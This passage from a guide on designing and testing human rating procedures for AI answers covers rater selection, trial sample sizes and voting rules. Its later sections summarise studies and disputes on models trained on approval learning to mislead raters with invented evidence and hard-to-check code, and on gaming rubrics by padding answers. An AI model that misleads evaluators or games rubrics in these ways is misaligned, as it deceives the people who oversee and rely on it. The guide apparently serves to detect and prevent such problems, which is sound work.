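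Even selecting raters with the short test gains almost four points in this example. A course with the average effect found in the debiasing trials, 0.26 standard deviations, would gain about 1.3 points. But selection requires four applicants for every rater hired, and it works only if applicants differ. If nobody in the pool knows about heat-resistant spores, choosing the best applicants will not get answer A rejected. Training and selection can also be combined by scoring applicants on new answers at the end of a practice session, so that people who learn quickly also score well.

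Sceptical raters let fewer errors pass in the emissions experiment, but hiring people for their scepticism would also lead to more false rejections. Selecting raters by d′ avoids this, provided that the selection test contains enough sound answers. Raters chosen for similar strengths may also make the same mistakes, which makes a majority vote less useful.

The designer can record each rater's test results by subject and use them to assign specialist questions, since a rater may be reliable in one subject but not another. For example, the parent of a young child may immediately reject answer A but approve a fluent, mistaken answer about inheritance tax.

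## Testing a combined procedure and keeping it up to date

A designer can find out which mistake raters make most often, start with the measure that addresses it, and add another only if a trial shows that the combination works better. This takes less time than giving raters a rubric, error marking, an evidence panel, a critique and a course all at once, and some of those measures may interfere with each other.

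### Matching the measure to the error

The designer can find out why raters accept answer A in the honey example by showing it to three groups. The first sees the usual screen, the second sees it with the sentence about spores highlighted, and the third sees the highlighted sentence beside a health agency's warning. Suppose 30% of raters with the usual screen reject the answer. If 75% reject it with the highlight, most of those who accepted it on the usual screen had skimmed past the sentence. If the share rises above 30% only in the group that sees the warning, they didn't know the fact. A highlight is also a clue that something is wrong, so the designer should highlight the decisive sentence in sound answers too.

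| Pattern in the test results | Likely cause | Measure to try first |
|---|---|---|
| A polished answer gets high marks on every quality, including correctness | Halo effect | Decomposed rubric with a minimum score for correctness |
| Raters catch the error only when they see a source | Missing fact | Evidence panel |
| Raters catch the error once the sentence stands out | Skimming | Error marking |
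| Knowledgeable raters miss errors in long or technical answers | Too much to check in the time | Critique |
| Raters agree on the facts but give different scores | Different standards | Norming |
| Raters who were right alone adopt the assistant's wrong verdict | Over-reliance | A verdict before the advice |

Most teams will show several of these patterns. The designer can count how many false acceptances come from each and start with the one that accounts for the most.

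### Testing two measures together

Suppose raters lack facts and also let polish affect their correctness scores, so the designer wants to test a panel and a rubric. In a factorial trial, software randomly assigns each rater to receive neither measure, only the rubric, only the panel, or both. To find the rubric's average effect, the designer compares all raters who had it with all who did not, and does the same for the panel. *Combining factorial and multi-arm multi-stage platform designs to evaluate multiple interventions efficiently*, a paper on medical trials, explains that if neither treatment changes the other's effect, one such trial can test both with the sample an ordinary trial needs for one.

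The averages mislead if the measures do affect each other. In this invented result, the figures are shares of flawed answers caught.

| | No panel | Panel |
|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 55% | 65% |
| Rubric | 65% | 60% |

The rubric adds 10 points when used without the panel and subtracts 5 when used with it. The average effect, a gain of 2.5 points, matches neither case. The difference between the two effects, −15 points, is the interaction. Raters with both measures may have spent their time on the passages and then rushed through the criteria. An interaction can also be positive, for example if raters have to check a rubric item about pasteurised honey and can find the answer in the panel.

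There is little evidence on which rating measures interact. Beck and colleagues found that no interaction between the features of their emissions task meaningfully changed their main results. But *Human-AI Complementarity* concludes that sending doubtful sentences to people and giving those people assistance "are not independent interventions". A different kind of assistance helped most on the doubtful sentences than across all the sentences. A designer who plans to use routing should therefore test a panel on the items that routing will send to raters.

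### How many judgements a trial needs

Suppose raters catch 55% of flawed answers and the designer wants to detect a rise to 65%. The usual choices are a two-sided test at the 5% level and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the rise is real. The number of judgements of flawed answers needed in each arm of the trial is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

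Here p₁ is 0.55 and p₂ is 0.65, while 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. The result is 373.

The formula assumes that all judgements are independent, but some raters are sharper than others, so one rater's judgements resemble each other. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives the standard correction for such groups of similar observations:

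design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here, m is the number of flawed answers per rater and the ICC is the correlation between judgements by the same rater. With ten answers per rater and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so each arm needs about 710 judgements from 71 raters. Doubling the number of flawed answers per rater still leaves 55 raters per arm. Each arm needs at least 38 raters no matter how many answers they judge, because extra answers only add information about the same people.

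The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption that a pilot can replace with an estimate. Beck and colleagues estimated a design effect of 1.25 from earlier annotations, which would mean a correlation of about 0.03 with ten figures per person. The sample size needs another correction if raters are trained in groups, since everyone in a session hears the same leader. The designer then has to assign whole sessions at random. With 20 raters per session and a correlation of 0.05 between them, the number of raters needed almost doubles.

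A factorial trial of the rubric and the panel needs 142 raters, about 36 in each of the four groups. *Guidance for protocol content and reporting of factorial randomised trials* explains that the designer multiplies the size of one arm by two (with and without the measure), not by four. A sample of 142 is enough to test each measure's average effect, but not the interaction between the two measures. The estimate of the interaction would have a margin of error of about 14 points either way, so the trial could easily miss an interaction of 10 points. To detect an interaction that size with 80% power, the trial would need about 570 raters. *Urgently seeking efficiency and sustainability of clinical trials in global health* likewise says that trials designed to test interactions often need four times the sample.

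A designer who cannot recruit 570 raters can use the smaller trial to choose a promising combination, then recruit new raters to test that combination directly against the simpler procedure.

Measuring the effect on sound answers can require an even larger trial. Detecting a rise in false rejections from 10% to 15% takes 683 judgements of sound answers per arm before the correction. With the same correlation, the trial needs 130 raters per arm if each judges ten sound answers, or 89 if each judges thirty. A trial large enough only for flawed answers could miss a rise in false rejections caused by a measure that makes raters stricter.

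The answers should also be varied. If every rater judges the same ten flawed answers, the trial may show only that the panel helps with those ten.

### Would more raters do as well?

The simplest alternative to these measures is to collect more independent ratings per answer and take the majority vote. In the DeepMind study, majority votes were several points more accurate than single ratings, but voting can't correct a mistake that most raters make.

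Suppose half of the flawed answers are plainly written and half are polished. Each rater catches 80% of the plainly written ones and 30% of the polished ones, and rejects 10% of sound answers. If the raters' mistakes are otherwise independent, five raters would produce these results.

| Share flagged as flawed | One rater | Majority of five | At least two of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed, plain | 80% | 94% | 99% |
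| Flawed, polished | 30% | 16% | 47% |
| All flawed answers | 55% | 55% | 73% |
| Sound answers | 10% | 1% | 8% |

Majority voting almost eliminates false rejections, but the five raters together catch no more flawed answers than one rater does. On polished answers like A, they do worse than a single rater, because each rater is more likely to be wrong than right. Rejecting an answer when any two raters flag it works much better, because the minority who noticed the problem can then reject the answer.

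Wen and colleagues found evidence that raters make the same mistakes. In their programming task, raters' verdicts correlated at 0.49 with whether the program was correct. If correctness were the only thing two raters' verdicts had in common, they would correlate with each other at about 0.24 (0.49²), but they correlated at 0.63. One likely reason is that raters typically tested programs with two or three simple inputs, so they all passed programs that failed only on harder ones.

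The designer should compare procedures at equal cost. Suppose raters earn $15 an hour and judge 25 answers an hour without a panel and 15 with one, roughly the speeds in different waves of the DeepMind study. A judgement then costs 60 cents without the panel and $1 with it. If the panel also costs $10,000 to build, the extra cost per answer depends on how many answers the project covers. The study's waves differed in other ways too, so the designer should time both procedures in the trial.

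| Answers to rate | Extra cost of the panel per answer | Extra plain ratings for the same money |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | $2.40 | 4 |
| 50,000 | $0.60 | 1 |

On the small project, the panel has to beat five raters without a panel. The designer can test this without an extra group. If the 36 or so raters without any measure judge about 70 different flawed answers between them, each answer gets about five ratings, and the designer can apply any voting rule to those ratings.

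### When a model learns from the ratings

These tests all use fixed answers, so they show only how a procedure works on the answers a model gives now. If a developer trains the model on the new ratings, the answers change. Suppose raters with a panel reject answer A but often accept a false claim when a real health agency's page appears beside it. Training will favour answers that cite such pages, whether or not the pages support the claim. The test set contained few such answers, so the trial could not have revealed the problem.

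In the best-known experiment on this, from 2024, Wen and colleagues trained small models to win human approval. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes to judge each answer about a long passage, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. The researchers compared how often these raters accepted wrong outputs before and after the model's training, on questions that the model got wrong both times.

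| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward model built for the task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three. Raters did not put less effort into checking the trained model's programs, since they spent slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the raters wrote. Its wrong answers about the passages used more convincing invented evidence and contradicted themselves less often. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the models improved and their mistakes misled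 people far less often.

Researchers disagree about whether ordinary training would have the same effect. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the software cut the stories so short that about 86 to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given the story. The language model therefore had no way to learn which answers were right and could improve its score only by sounding convincing. The software also shortened roughly a third of the programming problems.

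Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward, using full stories, a newer model and a prompt that made the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they used the shortened stories again, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The newer model or the prompt may therefore explain part of the difference, although in the reply's summary they attribute the pattern entirely to the missing text. They reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. They also accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

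In the LessWrong version of their reply, the original researchers answer that many companies' training software also shortens texts. They say they withheld the story from the reward model because real raters cannot check a long text in a few minutes. That reason explains giving the reward model limited information better than it explains withholding the whole story, since their own raters had the passage on the screen.

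The percentages from 2024 are therefore a poor guide to how much a current model would mislead raters. The experiment is more useful as a warning about what happens when a judge cannot see the evidence, as when a rater has answer A but no source. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) later found a similar pattern. Training on human feedback raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%. On a benchmark called Marketplace, it also led to more unverified claims, empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers and statements that were true but misleading.

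### Rubrics under training

A rubric can fail in training even if the judge applies it correctly. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical questions, with another AI scoring its answers against a rubric for each question. Three leading models then compared the answers from before and after training. They picked the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they were given the rubric, but the original model's answers on 78.4% when they were not.

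The judges also scored separate qualities from 1 to 7 without the rubric. Completeness had risen by 1.07 points, but factual correctness had fallen by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on items that rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, so the model could gain points by adding material. Only about 9% was on items that penalised errors or unwanted content.

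All the judges were AI models, so people might have rated the answers differently, and the link between item type and the decline is only a correlation. The result still gives designers good reason to check what a rubric leaves out before training on it. A honey rubric that scores only what the answer mentions would reward a model for adding a paragraph on cough syrup, even if the dose were wrong. The rubric should give some weight to items about errors, and people who have not seen it should judge a sample of the new answers.

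### Retesting during training

A developer can check for this problem during training. Every 20 training steps, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) has the training judge and a stronger judge from a different model family score the same new answers. It tracks both the gap between their scores and the share of criteria that the training judge marks as met but the stronger judge rejects.

When the raters are human, experts with more time and no assistant can replace the stronger judge. The designer has them check a random sample of approved answers from each version of the model. If approval rises while the experts find more errors in approved answers, training should stop until someone has fixed the procedure. About 430 approved answers from each version are enough to detect a rise from 5% to 10% in the share with errors.

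The designer also needs to know whether the answers or the raters have changed, which requires both old and new test answers.

| Flaws caught in old answers | Flaws caught in new answers | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| As many as before | Fewer | The new model's errors are harder to spot |
| Fewer | Fewer | Raters check less carefully, or the assistant has become less reliable |
| More | As many as before | Raters remember the old answers, or have improved while the errors became harder |

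The rubric can change during training too. The system in *MetaRubric* (2026) revises its criteria in response to the model's errors while preserving the original rubric's requirements. If designers do this with human raters, they should also score some answers from every version of the model with the original rubric. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether a higher score reflects a better model or an easier rubric.

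### Routine upkeep

Test answers wear out as raters learn to recognise them and models stop making the old mistakes. The best source of new ones is the errors that experts find in recently approved answers. Mahmoud and colleagues describe three ways in which their AI judges wrongly gave credit, each responsible for roughly a third of cases, and a designer can plant an error of each kind:

- **Half a requirement:** the answer rules out raw honey for babies but does not mention pasteurised honey.
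- **An unstated point:** the answer explains infant botulism so thoroughly that a rater may assume it also gave the age limit.
- **The right topic but the wrong claim:** the answer discusses infant botulism but says that it comes from cow's milk.

The proportions stayed nearly the same throughout training and with both a weak and a strong judge. Human raters may make different mistakes, so the designer should check which kinds they miss.

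The designer should retest the procedure before raters start using a new version of the model or the assistant, and also when the team changes a lot. Each rating should be recorded with the version of the assistant used, because a supplier may update the assistant without notice. Raters' skill changes more gradually. In the DeepMind study, the panel stopped helping once raters had more practice, which a single trial at the start would not have shown.

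The designer can notice such changes by keeping a small, randomly chosen group working without the measure. If the main group is very large, this small group needs about 37 raters, each judging ten flawed test answers a month, for the designer to detect a difference of ten points. But running a significance test every month carries about a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, so a surprising result needs a second test before anyone changes the procedure.

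Several signs suggest that a measure should go:

- Raters without it do as well, and the confidence interval rules out a gain large enough to justify the cost.
- It shifts the criterion (c) without raising d′, and the project does not need stricter raters.
- Raters go through the motions, for instance by giving every criterion the same score or pasting the same objection into every form.
- More raters than before accept planted mistakes in the panel or critique.

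A non-significant result is a weak reason to drop a measure, because a small trial can miss a useful effect. It is also safer to remove one measure at a time and let a random group of raters keep it for another month or two. Raters who lose a claim-checking panel, for example, may keep checking claims out of habit for a few weeks, so an immediate comparison could make the panel seem unnecessary.
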